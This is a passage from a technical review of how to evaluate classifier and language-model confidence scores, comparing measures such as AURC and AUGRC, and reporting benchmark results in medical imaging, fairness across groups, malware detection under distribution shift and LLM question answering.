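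This measure is easy to interpret, but a system that errs once in a thousand decisions and one that errs once in three get the same value if their scores separate right decisions from wrong ones equally well. It also requires each decision to be either right or wrong. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) studies software that outlines organs and tumours in scans, where an outline can be slightly or badly off. It gives the example of four outlines with errors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. Swapping the confidence scores of the first two has the same effect on the rank correlation between confidence and error as swapping those of the last two. But an operator who accepts only the top-ranked outline would see the error rise from 0.1 to 0.5 after the first swap and stay the same after the second.

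The risk–coverage curve depends on both the error rate and how the score ranks the cases. The analyst accepts cases one at a time, from most to least confident, and at each step records the error rate among the cases accepted so far. The table also lists generalized risk, which is the number of errors among the accepted cases divided by all ten cases.

| Coverage | Confidence of the last case accepted | That decision | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
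|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | Right | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.97 | Wrong | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.95 | Right | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.93 | Right | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.90 | Right | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.85 | Right | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.80 | Right | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.70 | Wrong | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.60 | Right | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.55 | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks, and lower is better. Here it is about 0.237. Random ordering would give 0.30 on average, because the expected risk at every coverage would equal the overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses random ordering as its baseline. The ideal ordering, with the seven right decisions first and the three wrong ones last, would give 0.065. The excess AURC is the actual area minus the ideal one, here 0.172,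 and is the same quantity as the gap area that Rabanser and Papernot measured.

A more accurate system can have a smaller gap even if its confidence scores are no better at picking out errors, as with the two Gemma 3 models. Excess AURC is therefore a fair way to compare two scores for the same decisions, but a poor way to compare systems with different error rates.

Published areas may also be calculated differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides by the width of the range they cover, which would give 0.246 for the ten cases instead of 0.237. The difference is small, but it could change the ranking of two scores with similar areas.

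### Why Traub and colleagues proposed another area

The error in second place contributes 0.193 of that 0.237 AURC because it raises the selective risk at nine of the ten coverages, by as much as 0.50. The errors in eighth and tenth place contribute 0.034 and 0.010.

Suppose the top two cases swap places, so that the most confident decision is wrong. AURC rises to 0.337, which is worse than random ordering, but failure AUROC falls only from 14/21 to 13/21, still well above chance. Swapping the bottom two cases instead would lower failure AUROC by the same amount, because it also puts one more pair in the wrong order, but it would raise AURC by only 0.011.

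Traub and colleagues object to this imbalance. They argue that selective risk, which describes the cases that pass a particular threshold, is the wrong quantity to average over all thresholds. When few cases are accepted, the denominator is small, so one error has a large effect. They propose averaging the generalized risk instead, and call the result the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). For the ten cases, the AUGRC is 0.13, and either swap raises it by 0.01.

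AUGRC also has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − failure AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)².

The first term is the amount that ranking errors add, and the second is the value AUGRC would have if the ranking were ideal. AUGRC equals half the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, the one with the higher confidence is wrong. Improving either accuracy or failure AUROC while the other stays the same always improves AUGRC, but doesn't always improve AURC.

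For the ten cases, the formula gives 0.07 + 0.045 = 0.115, whereas averaging the ten values in the table gives 0.13. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, explains that the average uses the risk at the end of each step, while the lower figure comes from joining the points with straight lines. The average is higher by the error rate divided by twice the number of cases, or 0.30/20 = 0.015. The gap shrinks as the test set grows, but Kuboyama warns that it can change which system wins a comparison.

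Traub and colleagues tested whether the choice of area matters in practice by ranking 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The two measures gave a different top three on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, a score that a network learns during training was eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC. A rival with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of errors did better by AURC because the learned score had a few errors at very high confidence. Of the 446 errors, the four that affected AURC most were on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled, so some of them may have been mistakes in the ground truth.

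The researchers repeated the rankings on 500 resampled test sets and found them stable for each measure, so chance is unlikely to explain why the two measures disagree. The case for AUGRC comes from the arithmetic above, since the experiment shows only that the measures disagree.

### The case for keeping AURC

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, chose excess AURC over AUGRC as their main measure. They want high-confidence errors to count heavily because those errors stay accepted as the threshold rises. For example, a malicious app that a scanner labels safe with 99% confidence will reach users under almost any review policy. In their tests, methods ranked similarly under the two measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

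*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) proves that AURC is a weighted average of errors. Each case has the weight −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of cases with confidence no higher than its own. The weights average 1, so AURC is the ordinary error rate reweighted to count confident errors more heavily. A case in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has 4.6. The usual estimate is biased in small samples but converges on the true value as the sample grows. This answers worries about whether analysts can estimate AURC, but it doesn't address Traub and colleagues' objection to the weights themselves.

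Whether those weights are right depends on how the operator plans to use the scores. Errors at the very top matter a great deal to an operator who will accept only the most confident tenth of cases. If the operator will accept 85%, an error at 0.99 does the same harm as one at 0.91, because both are accepted. AUGRC is the better summary for that operator, and anyone who uses AURC should recheck the ground truth for the most confident errors before relying on the result.

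Both areas can also look good when the result at the threshold in use is bad. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a method whose area looked good because it beat its rivals when it accepted 50–70% of cases, even though it did worse than they did at 80%. Traub and colleagues recommend using areas to develop and compare methods, and selective risk at a fixed threshold to judge a particular application.

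Comparing scores by area can also require many ground-truth labels. An analyst comparing the accuracy of two classifiers needs ground truth only for the cases where their answers differ. Two confidence scores for the same classifier apply to the same answers, but AUGRC depends on how highly each score ranks the errors, so every case might matter. With 10,000 images, Kuboyama had to read 68–91% of the labels to be certain which score had the lowest AUGRC.

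### Measures an operator can act on

*Coverage at a required accuracy* is the largest share of cases that an operator can accept while keeping accuracy at or above a target. In the ten-case example, a target of 80% allows coverage of 70%, with the threshold at 0.80. A target of 90% allows only 10%, because every larger group includes the error at 0.97 and has an accuracy below 90%. Small changes in the target can have effects this large in real systems too. In the test by Alves and Vermeersch, Laya's coverage fell from 57.3% at a 90% target to 0.2% at a 95% target.

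Such drops are hard to predict from failure AUROC. Four of the scores that Alves and Vermeersch tested had the same failure AUROC, 0.80, but their coverage at 95% accuracy ranged from 9.0% to 22.7%. Coverage at a high accuracy target depends almost entirely on the most confident cases, while failure AUROC weights pairs from the whole ranking equally.

The operator should measure a threshold's accuracy on separate cases from those used to choose it, since the threshold may fit chance patterns in the original sample. When Alves and Vermeersch chose a threshold for 97% accuracy on nine-tenths of their data and tested it on the rest, one method reached only 94.2%, which is nearly double the intended error rate of 3%.

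*Error capture at a fixed review budget* suits a team that can check a set number of cases. With three reviews, the operator of the ten-case system would check the decisions at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55 and find two of the three errors, a capture rate of 67%. Three random reviews would find 30% of the errors on average. The capture rate needs to be reported with this baseline, because the baseline changes with the workload. Herzog and colleagues used a budget of 400 apps a month, while the number of apps arriving each month varied from about 1,700 to 5,600. Random checks would have caught 7% of errors in the busiest month and 24% in the quietest.

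This measure also assumes that reviewers can wait for all the cases to arrive and then review those with the lowest scores. A bank that must decide on each payment within seconds needs a threshold fixed in advance, and the number of payments below it will vary. An operator like this should measure the size of the review queue as well as the share of errors in it.

*The number of usable thresholds* is the number of distinct scores, because a threshold accepts either all the cases with a given score or none of them. The ten-case system has ten. Suppose its vendor reported only "high" for confidences of at least 0.90, "medium" for 0.70 to 0.89 and "low" for the rest. The operator could then accept five cases with 80% accuracy, eight with 75%, or all ten with 70%, but could no longer accept seven with 86% accuracy, as the original scores allowed.

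Large groups of tied scores can rule out automation. In *Beveridge* (2026), five language models each gave their highest confidence score to between 23% and 67% of their answers. For every model, fewer than 95% of those answers were correct, so none could meet a 95% accuracy target at any coverage. AURC can hide this problem. *ShiftGuard* (2026) and Herzog and colleagues compute it by averaging over random orderings of tied cases, which is fair but includes coverages that no threshold can reach.

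All the measures so far treat every error as equally harmful. Suppose the error at 0.97 is a missed fraud costing 500 and the error at 0.55 is a wrongly blocked payment costing 50. Swapping the two errors would leave every figure in this section unchanged, but the undetected error at 70% coverage would cost 50 instead of 500. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that AURC can give a better score to the system whose errors cost more. Where costs differ this much, the operator should add up the costs of accepted errors and reviews at each threshold.

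| Question | Measure | Result for the ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| Can people take the stated confidence at face value? | ECE, with the bins specified | 0.124 with two bins |
| How good are the scores as probabilities, counting both calibration and ranking? | Brier score | 0.197 |
| How well do the scores separate right from wrong decisions? | Failure AUROC | 0.67 |
| Which method has the fewest errors among accepted cases, with extra weight on confident errors? | AURC | 0.237 |
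| Which method lets the fewest errors through, averaged over all coverages? | AUGRC | 0.115 by the formula |
| How much work can go through unreviewed at 80% accuracy? | Coverage at a required accuracy | 70% |
| How many of the errors will three reviews find? | Error capture at a fixed budget | 2 of 3 |
| How finely can the operator adjust the threshold? | Number of distinct scores | 10 |

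## Benchmark experiments with trained classifiers

Most experiments on the confidence of trained classifiers build on two papers from 2017. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were usually overconfident, and that fitting a single temperature parameter removed most of the overconfidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel studied how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, credit them with the simplest confidence score in use, the largest of the network's class probabilities. With two classes, this is max(*s*, 1 − *s*). The score needs no extra training or computing, so researchers use it as the baseline for more complex scores.

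Overconfidence persists. An image classifier in *ShiftGuard* had an average confidence of 0.981 on a set of held-out images but got 92.4% of them right. More surprisingly, most of the scores that researchers have proposed since 2017 to replace the baseline did no better than it when compared on equal terms.

### Scores that change the errors they have to find

Some methods compute a new score from a finished classifier's output, while others change the classifier itself. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of the network. A common method runs each image through the network 50 times with different parts off and averages the answers. A classifier trained and run this way makes different mistakes from the original. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that using failure AUROC to compare the two classifiers'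 scores then means testing each score on a different set of errors.

Suppose a classifier makes 500 errors and its score has a failure AUROC of 0.80. A new training method produces a worse classifier, which makes the same 500 errors and another 500 on badly blurred images, where its confidence is lowest. Every correct decision has a higher score than every new error, so the failure AUROC is 1.00 for the new errors alone and 0.90 for all 1,000, the average of 0.80 and 1.00. The new method therefore seems much better at finding errors, even though the classifier makes twice as many and the original 500 are as hard to find as before.

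ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Its developers had reported a better failure AUROC than dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate. By AURC, which reflects both accuracy and how well the scores separate errors from correct predictions, dropout was ahead on CIFAR-100 (0.067 against 0.073, where lower is better) and very slightly ahead on CIFAR-10. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC because it reflects both. Traub, Bungert and colleagues later objected to the weight it gives to confident errors.

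Jaeger and colleagues found another mismatch in research on "out-of-distribution" detection, which means detecting inputs unlike the training data. Researchers in this field usually say they want to catch a classifier's mistakes, but they test whether a score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. This test penalizes a score for flagging a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong.

### How the baseline fared

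Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from these separate fields by testing 13 scores on six image collections, including tumour slides, wildlife camera photographs and house numbers. Some test images resembled the training images, some had one of 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, some came from new hospitals or showed new subtypes, and some showed things outside the trained classes.

The maximum probability, from a single run or averaged over dropout runs, came first or close to first in nearly all conditions except the last. On the wildlife photographs, its single-run version had an AURC of 0.062, compared with 0.096 to 0.143 for three scores designed specifically to detect errors or unfamiliar inputs.

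The detailed results are more mixed than that summary. On tumour slides, ConfidNet beat both versions of the baseline, with an AURC of 0.005 against 0.010 and 0.007, and it kept a small lead on slides from a new hospital. Results on these slides varied so much that the researchers trained each model ten times instead of five. The choice of baseline version also matters. With a transformer, a newer type of network, dropout did marginally better than a single run on slides like those in training. On the new hospital's slides, however, its AURC was 0.304, compared with 0.063 for the single run, so an operator who had chosen dropout for its results on familiar slides would have had the worse version for the new hospital.

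For images of entirely new things, the best scores often came from out-of-distribution research. One such score measures an image's distance from the training images in the network's internal representation. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with photographs from another collection mixed in, this distance had an AURC of 0.222, against 0.255 for the baseline. But on a collection of everyday objects and animals it was worse than the baseline, both on familiar subtypes (0.0047 against 0.0019) and on new ones (0.159 against 0.105). Whether to use distance therefore depends on which kinds of unfamiliar cases the operator expects, and these are difficult to predict.

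Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding had lowered the baseline's performance. Computers usually store probabilities in 32 bits, about seven significant digits, so a probability very close to 1 gets rounded to exactly 1. Cases rounded this way are tied, and their order is lost. This happened to 82% of images for the transformer on CIFAR-10. Storing the numbers in 64 bits raised failure AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949, although the network and its decisions stayed the same. A vendor that rounds confidence to whole percentages loses far more of the order, and an operator may be able to recover it by asking for the raw scores.

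But a different score can outperform the maximum-probability baseline. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) tested a score that divides the largest raw class score by a measure of the overall size of the raw scores. This doesn't change the classifier's decisions, so both scores were tested on the same errors. The test used a standard network trained on ImageNet and measured how many images an operator could accept after a distribution shift while keeping the network's accuracy on ordinary images. Under every shift tested, the new score allowed the operator to accept more images than the maximum probability did. With either score, the operator had to reject some images to restore the original accuracy, and would need ground truth from the new conditions to find the right threshold.

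### The same result with text

Varshney and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 17 text datasets. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another, to spot duplicate questions and to answer questions about a passage. They used ordinary test data, text from other sources and adversarial test sets. The adversarial sets were written to defeat shortcuts, for example by pairing sentences that contain the same words but differ in meaning.

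None of the methods beat the maximum probability consistently and by a useful margin. With AURC scaled from 0 to 100, dropout improved it by an average of 0.28 on the sentence-pair tasks with ordinary data, but by only 0.08 with text from other sources. On the adversarial duplicate questions, dropout made AURC worse by about 1.75. The researchers explain that the individual dropout runs were inaccurate on these questions, so this result reflects worse decisions as well as any change in ranking.

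One exception was a dataset of sentence pairs, where a small model that combined the classifier's answer with its probabilities could rank errors better than the probabilities alone. This was possible because the classifier's accuracy varied with its answer. The classifier was right 94% of the time when it answered that one sentence followed from the other, 91% when it answered that they contradicted each other, and 76% when it answered "neutral". A full language model trained to read the text and predict whether the answer was right did worse than the baseline in nearly every case.

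All of these experiments used BERT-base, an early and small language model, and they cover only methods available by 2022, but they agree with the image results. *ShiftGuard* gives a recent small example. Its classifier made 708 errors on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The maximum probability had a failure AUROC of 0.923 and a simple distance score had 0.822. A model that combined distance with two confidence measures had 0.881, so adding distance made the ranking worse than using the maximum probability alone.

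How much worse the combined score performs than the maximum probability depends on the threshold. If an operator accepted only the most trusted half of the images, they would accept 34 errors using the combined score and 8 using the maximum probability. If they reviewed the least trusted tenth, they would catch 422 errors using the combined score and 425 using the maximum probability.

### Two medical test sets

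A classifier can be well calibrated and still assign high confidence to most of its errors. In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell two types of brain tumour, glioma and meningioma, apart on MRI scans. It got 19 of 450 test cases wrong. The researchers describe the network as well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.0165, but 15 of the 19 errors had a confidence above 0.9. They conclude that confidence alone can't reliably flag such errors for a clinician.

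*MLHNet-Lung* (Hanif, Ahmed and Raza, 2026) sorted CT images of lungs into three types of cancer and normal tissue. The network got 76 of 1,300 test images wrong, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041. Its mean confidence was 0.963 when it was right and 0.475 when it was wrong. A threshold of 0.70 would have flagged 70 of the 76 errors and 42 correct answers, or 112 images in all.

| | Brain MRI (Pagonis and colleagues) | Lung CT (Hanif and colleagues) |
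|---|---|---|
| Errors | 19 of 450 | 76 of 1,300 |
| ECE | 0.0165 | 0.041 |
| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Flagged | 15 (3.3%) | 112 (8.6%) |
| Flag precision | 4 of 15 (27%) | 70 of 112 (63%) |
| Error capture rate | 4 of 19 (21%) | 70 of 76 (92%) |
| Selective risk | 15 of 435 (3.4%) | 6 of 1,188 (0.5%) |

The brain-tumour score does carry some information about errors. Four of the 15 scans it flagged were errors, whereas a random 15 would have contained fewer than one on average. Even a perfect score would have missed four errors if it had flagged only 15 scans. The threshold of 0.9 flagged so few because 97% of the scans scored above it. The counts don't show whether a higher threshold, such as 0.95, would have caught many more errors without also flagging hundreds of correct decisions.

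Pagonis and colleagues trained the network with label smoothing, which may explain the crowding. This method teaches a network to aim for slightly less than full confidence. With their setting and two classes, the standard form has a target of 0.95 for the right answer. The network was right on 95.8% of the scans, so a useless constant score of 0.95 would have an ECE of 0.008, about half that of the real scores.

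ECE is a poor guide to error capture here because it weights every case equally and about 95% of the cases are right. Errors affect it only by lowering the accuracy of the bins they fall in. Fifteen errors among 435 confident decisions lower accuracy to 96.6%, which matches confidence scores in the mid-nineties, so the scores are well calibrated even though 15 patients have the wrong diagnosis.

The table is a poor basis for ranking the two networks. Their thresholds and review workloads differ. With two classes, the winning probability can't be below 0.5, so the brain-tumour network could not have averaged 0.475 on its errors, however unsure it was. The counts are also small. If the 19 errors are a random sample of those the brain-tumour network would make, the 95% confidence interval for its capture rate runs from about 6% to 46%.

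The lung study has a larger count, but its results are less reliable. The public image collection that Hanif and colleagues used doesn't identify patients, so images of one patient may be in both the training and the test set, which would make the test too easy. Their figures are also inconsistent. They report that most of the 1,300 images had a confidence between 0.80 and 1.00, and that 97.3% of those were right. That implies at least 18 errors above 0.80, which contradicts the figure of only six above 0.70. With 18 such errors, the threshold would have caught at most 58 of the 76 errors, or 76%.

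The brain-tumour data have a different flaw. The gliomas and meningiomas came from separate collections, and even healthy tissue differed in brightness between collections, so the network may partly have learned to recognise where a scan came from. That difference would be missing in a hospital that uses the same scanner for both kinds of tumour, and the accuracy and the pattern of confidence might not hold there.

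### When the average improves and a group loses out

A threshold can work well overall but badly for some groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets in which classifiers were known to rely on a misleading shortcut. One task was to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, so a classifier can do well by looking for the drain. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no drain, who are the ones not yet treated, according to the Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of the work.

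Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets. The worst-performing group fared differently:

- On sentence pairs, accepting only the most confident half of the decisions raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The second-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.
- On the chest X-rays, photographs of birds and online comments, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
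- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise hair colour, the worst group's accuracy started below 50% and fell as the threshold rose. The more confident the classifier was about this group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the confidence if the decision is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Confidence is on a scale where 0 means a probability of 0.5 and 1 means about 0.88. A threshold removes the cases with margins near zero, both right and wrong, and keeps the two tails. If most of a group's margins are positive, the right-hand tail is larger and accuracy rises. If a shortcut misleads the classifier about most of a group, the left-hand tail, which contains the errors, is larger and accuracy falls. For symmetrical distributions that meet a mild condition, as bell curves do, they prove that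 accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more and falls steadily if it starts lower.

Suppose the margins of two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.5 for the large group and −0.5 for the small group. The operator sets the threshold at 1.

| | Large group (95% of cases) | Small group (5%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no threshold | 93% | 31% | 90% |
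| Coverage with the threshold | 70% | 38% | 68% |
| Accuracy among accepted cases | 99% | 18% | 97% |

The small group accounts for 72% of the errors among accepted cases, up from 35% of all errors without a threshold, even though the overall result looks like a success. A larger share of its members also have to wait for a review, because the threshold flags 62% of them, compared with 30% of the large group.

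A group can fall further behind the others even if its own accuracy rises. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each real score with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but picks each kind at random, regardless of group. In the example, the hypothetical score would raise the small group's accuracy to 60% and leave the overall accuracy at 97%. The real scores did substantially worse than the hypothetical ones for the worst groups. Using dropout instead of the maximum probability gave similar results.

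Jones and colleagues got better results by retraining the networks to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst, which brought the groups' accuracies closer together. Raising the confidence threshold then improved accuracy for the worst group on every dataset, about as fast as it would have with the imaginary score. This method requires group labels for the training data, which operators often don't have.

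These experiments show that the harm can happen, but not how often. The researchers chose datasets with strong shortcuts, and they selected the X-rays so that drains and fluid appeared together even more often than in the original collection. An operator can find out whether a system causes this harm only by splitting the ground-truth results by group, because the average does not reveal it.

Later work has mostly extended the concern. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that withholding uncertain decisions can widen disparities because uncertainty is concentrated in groups with little training data. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that confidence thresholds disadvantage small subgroups most, and proposes deciding those subgroups' cases by consistency with the larger groups that contain them. Rabanser and Papernot add that an institution could use low confidence as a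 pretext for not serving people it would rather avoid.

*FairlyUncertain* (2024) measured a different outcome, the gap between groups' rates of positive decisions. Withholding uncertain decisions reduced the error rate, but it sometimes narrowed this gap and sometimes widened it, much as withholding decisions at random did. These results give operators no reason to expect that a confidence threshold will also make outcomes fairer.

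### When conditions stay the same

Distribution shift can damage a flagging system in three ways. The stated confidence can stop matching accuracy, errors can move up the confidence ranking, or a threshold that used to flag the right number of cases can start to flag too many or too few. Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* includes no experiment with shifted data, but it provides a baseline for what a threshold can achieve without shift.

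The experiment used 1,000 labelled images to look for a threshold at which the error rate among accepted images was almost certainly below 5%. For entropy, a score that measures how spread out the class probabilities are, the chosen threshold accepted 846 of these images, of which 15 (1.8%) were wrong. The upper limit on the true error rate was 4.0%, after allowing for chance and for having compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. On 10,000 new images, the same threshold accepted 85%, and 2.05% of those were wrong, well below the upper limit.

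With only 250 labelled images, the entropy score still guaranteed the 5% limit on the error rate while accepting 71% of new images. No threshold on the distance score, or on the score that combined distance with confidence, gave that guarantee. Their weaker ranking left more errors among the accepted images, and with so few labelled images, the upper bound on the error rate stayed above 5%.

Calibration and ranking also gave different results for the combined score. It was slightly better calibrated than a combination without distance, with an ECE of 0.019 compared with 0.026, but clearly worse at ranking errors. The threshold worked, though the guarantee holds only if future images come from the same population as the labelled ones.

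### When conditions change

In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, results were much worse on corrupted images and on images from new hospitals. With the older type of network, the baseline's AURC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.006 to 0.093 when the images were corrupted, and on the tumour slides it rose from 0.010 to 0.143 at a new hospital. AURC rises with the error rate as well as with poorer ranking, so these figures don't show how much of the increase came from ranking.

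*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) treats this as a ranking problem. It covers corrupted inputs and new classes in a single framework and proposes two margin-based scores, which measure how far the top class is ahead of the others. Both work with any trained classifier without retraining. But a better score doesn't determine where an operator should set the threshold after a shift, and the threshold can be wrong even when the ranking is good.

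The fullest evidence on both problems comes from malware detection, where the data keep shifting because attackers keep changing their software. Herzog and colleagues tested 16 combinations of Android malware detector and confidence score month by month from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, a detector classified the new apps and then learned from the correct labels for 400 of them, chosen mainly because their classifications were uncertain.

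Even with this regular retraining, the scores were weak at ranking errors and usually got weaker over time. The 400 least certain apps in a month contained between 17% and 31% of that month's errors, depending on the detector and score, compared with about 12% for 400 apps chosen at random. Detectors typically got about 8% of apps wrong, or about 275 of 3,400 apps in a month, so a perfect score could have placed all the errors among the 400. Failure AUROC fell over the period for 13 of the 16 combinations. For DRMD, the detector with the best overall results, it fell from 0.74 in the first six months to 0.62 in the last six.

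Among the 1% of apps with the highest DRMD confidence scores, 13% of decisions were wrong, which is more than DRMD's average error rate. For CADE, a method that measures an app's distance from typical training examples, the figure was 17%. No threshold that accepts a useful share of apps would catch these errors. CADE is based on the assumption that mistakes happen on unusual apps, but many of its mistakes were on apps that looked ordinary.

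The threshold also failed to keep the number of flagged apps steady. At the start of each month, Herzog and colleagues set it at the level that would have flagged an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. On average, that should have flagged 11.7% of apps. Thirteen of the 16 combinations flagged fewer, some as few as 8.9%, while the detectors were getting worse at finding malware. For 12 of those 13, the shortfall grew over time. One combination flagged 23.6%, about twice the intended share. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, had cited earlier findings that abstention rates are hard to hold steady under shift and that confidence estimates drift. Herzog and colleagues did not measure calibration error, so it is unclear whether the stated confidence also drifted away from accuracy.

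They also found that withholding uncertain decisions often lowered the score on the remaining ones. They measured F1, which combines the share of malware that a detector finds with the share of its malware alerts that are right. F1 among accepted apps was lower than F1 for all apps in nine of the 16 combinations. This can happen even when the flags are good. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and a detector finds 60 of them, misses 40 and raises 40 false alarms. Its F1 is 2 × 60 / (2 × 60 + 40 + 40) = 0.60. A threshold then flags 30 of the correct detections and 20 of the false alarms. Flag precision is 40%, five times the overall error rate of 8%, but F1 among the accepted apps is 2 × 30 / (2 × 30 + 20 + 40) = 0.50, because half the correct detections have been withheld.

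A reviewer would presumably confirm those 30 detections, so the drop in F1 doesn't mean that more malware reaches users. But the choice of score does depend on what happens to flagged cases. Herzog and colleagues applied two scores to the decisions of one detector, which had an F1 of 39% with nothing withheld. The maximum probability caught 27% of errors within the monthly budget and left an F1 of 26% among accepted apps. The other score, based on how well an app fits with its nearest training examples, caught 17% of errors and left an F1 of 43%. An operator with reviewers would prefer the first score, but the second may be better if nobody checks the withheld cases.

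Herzog and colleagues labeled an app malicious if at least two antivirus programs detected it and left out apps that only one detected, so the results don't cover the most ambiguous apps. Detection performance also didn't decline steadily on every older dataset they tried. But confidence scores can get worse at ranking right decisions above wrong ones even where detection improves. On one of those datasets, a detector that learned from 50 new labels a month gained 1.8 points of F1 per month, while its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46. By the end, a wrong decision was slightly more likely than not to have higher confidence than a right one.

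## Experiments with language models

An image classifier computes a probability for every class on a fixed list, so each decision comes with a probability. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which doesn't produce a probability that the finished answer is right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why such a probability is hard to derive. The same answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability. Training models to follow instructions also skews their token probabilities. And the number of possible texts grows so fast with length that nobody can add up the probabilities of all the correct ones. Operators therefore have to construct a confidence score, commonly in one of five ways.

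### Five ways to construct a score

The first method uses the token probabilities themselves. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a common score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. For *N* tokens,

score = exp((log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*N*).

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is their geometric mean, 0.71. Multiplying the probabilities would give 0.36, and longer answers would get lower scores just for being longer. How well the score detects errors also depends on which tokens the operator includes. When Alves and Vermeersch averaged over the answer alone, failure AUROC was 0.80. When they included everything the model wrote, about four-fifths of which was formatting and explanation, it fell to 0.64.

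An operator can instead ask the model to state a percentage. This works with any model and takes little extra computation, but it can make the answers less accurate. On six reading-comprehension datasets, Alves and Vermeersch's model got 65.4% of questions right normally and 60.4% when it also had to write a confidence score.

The third method measures agreement. The operator asks the same question perhaps ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many answers match. This takes ten times as much computation and needs a rule for deciding when two wordings mean the same thing. It also misses any mistake that the model repeats every time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a failure AUROC of 0.999 for ten answers from Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. However, the score used was the number of correct answers among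 the ten, which an operator can't calculate unless ground truth is available. The figure reflects how consistent the model was. On 85% of a separate set of 2,000 trivia questions, its ten attempts were either all right or all wrong.

The operator can also give the question and the answer to another model and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. The same model can do this in a fresh conversation, as it did in Alves and Vermeersch's experiment.

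Finally, an operator with access to a model's internal states can train a small classifier on them to predict whether an answer is right. Alves and Vermeersch trained a logistic regression on about 75,000 graded answers, using the 2,304 numbers in the model's last layer at the final token. For closed models, whose internal states are hidden, they trained other classifiers on the text of the passage, question and answer.

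The trained classifier did best in both studies that compared these scores on finished answers. On 1,000 trivia questions, Cacioli measured a failure AUROC of 0.55 for stated percentages, 0.70 for a score based on the first token's probabilities and 0.81 for a classifier on the internal states. Alves and Vermeersch's figures were 0.57 for stated percentages, 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.88 for the classifier.

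Different confidence scores can also vary considerably for the same text. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied three scores to the written reasoning of models that work through a problem before answering. One of these models, QwQ-32B, got 87% of problems right on a mathematics competition and 11% on a set of very hard expert questions. From the competition to the expert questions, its average confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.61 when measured by token probabilities, from 0.79 to 0.70 by agreement, and from 0.89 to 0.82 by a score that also used internal states. These scores describe steps of reasoning, not final answers, but an operator who read any of them as the chance of a correct answer would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy on the hard questions.

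### How much work a small model's scores could automate

Alves and Vermeersch mainly asked how many answers an operator could accept without review. They had the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 answer 10,541 questions from SQuAD, in which the answer appears in a supplied passage, and 164 from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. An automatic grader checked the model's answers against reference answers and marked 81% right. For each score, they then looked for the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers met a target accuracy. They also applied the scores to 8,724 questions from six datasets that they hadn't used in training.

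| Score | ECE before rescaling | Failure AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Same target, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on internal states | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Best text-only classifier (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
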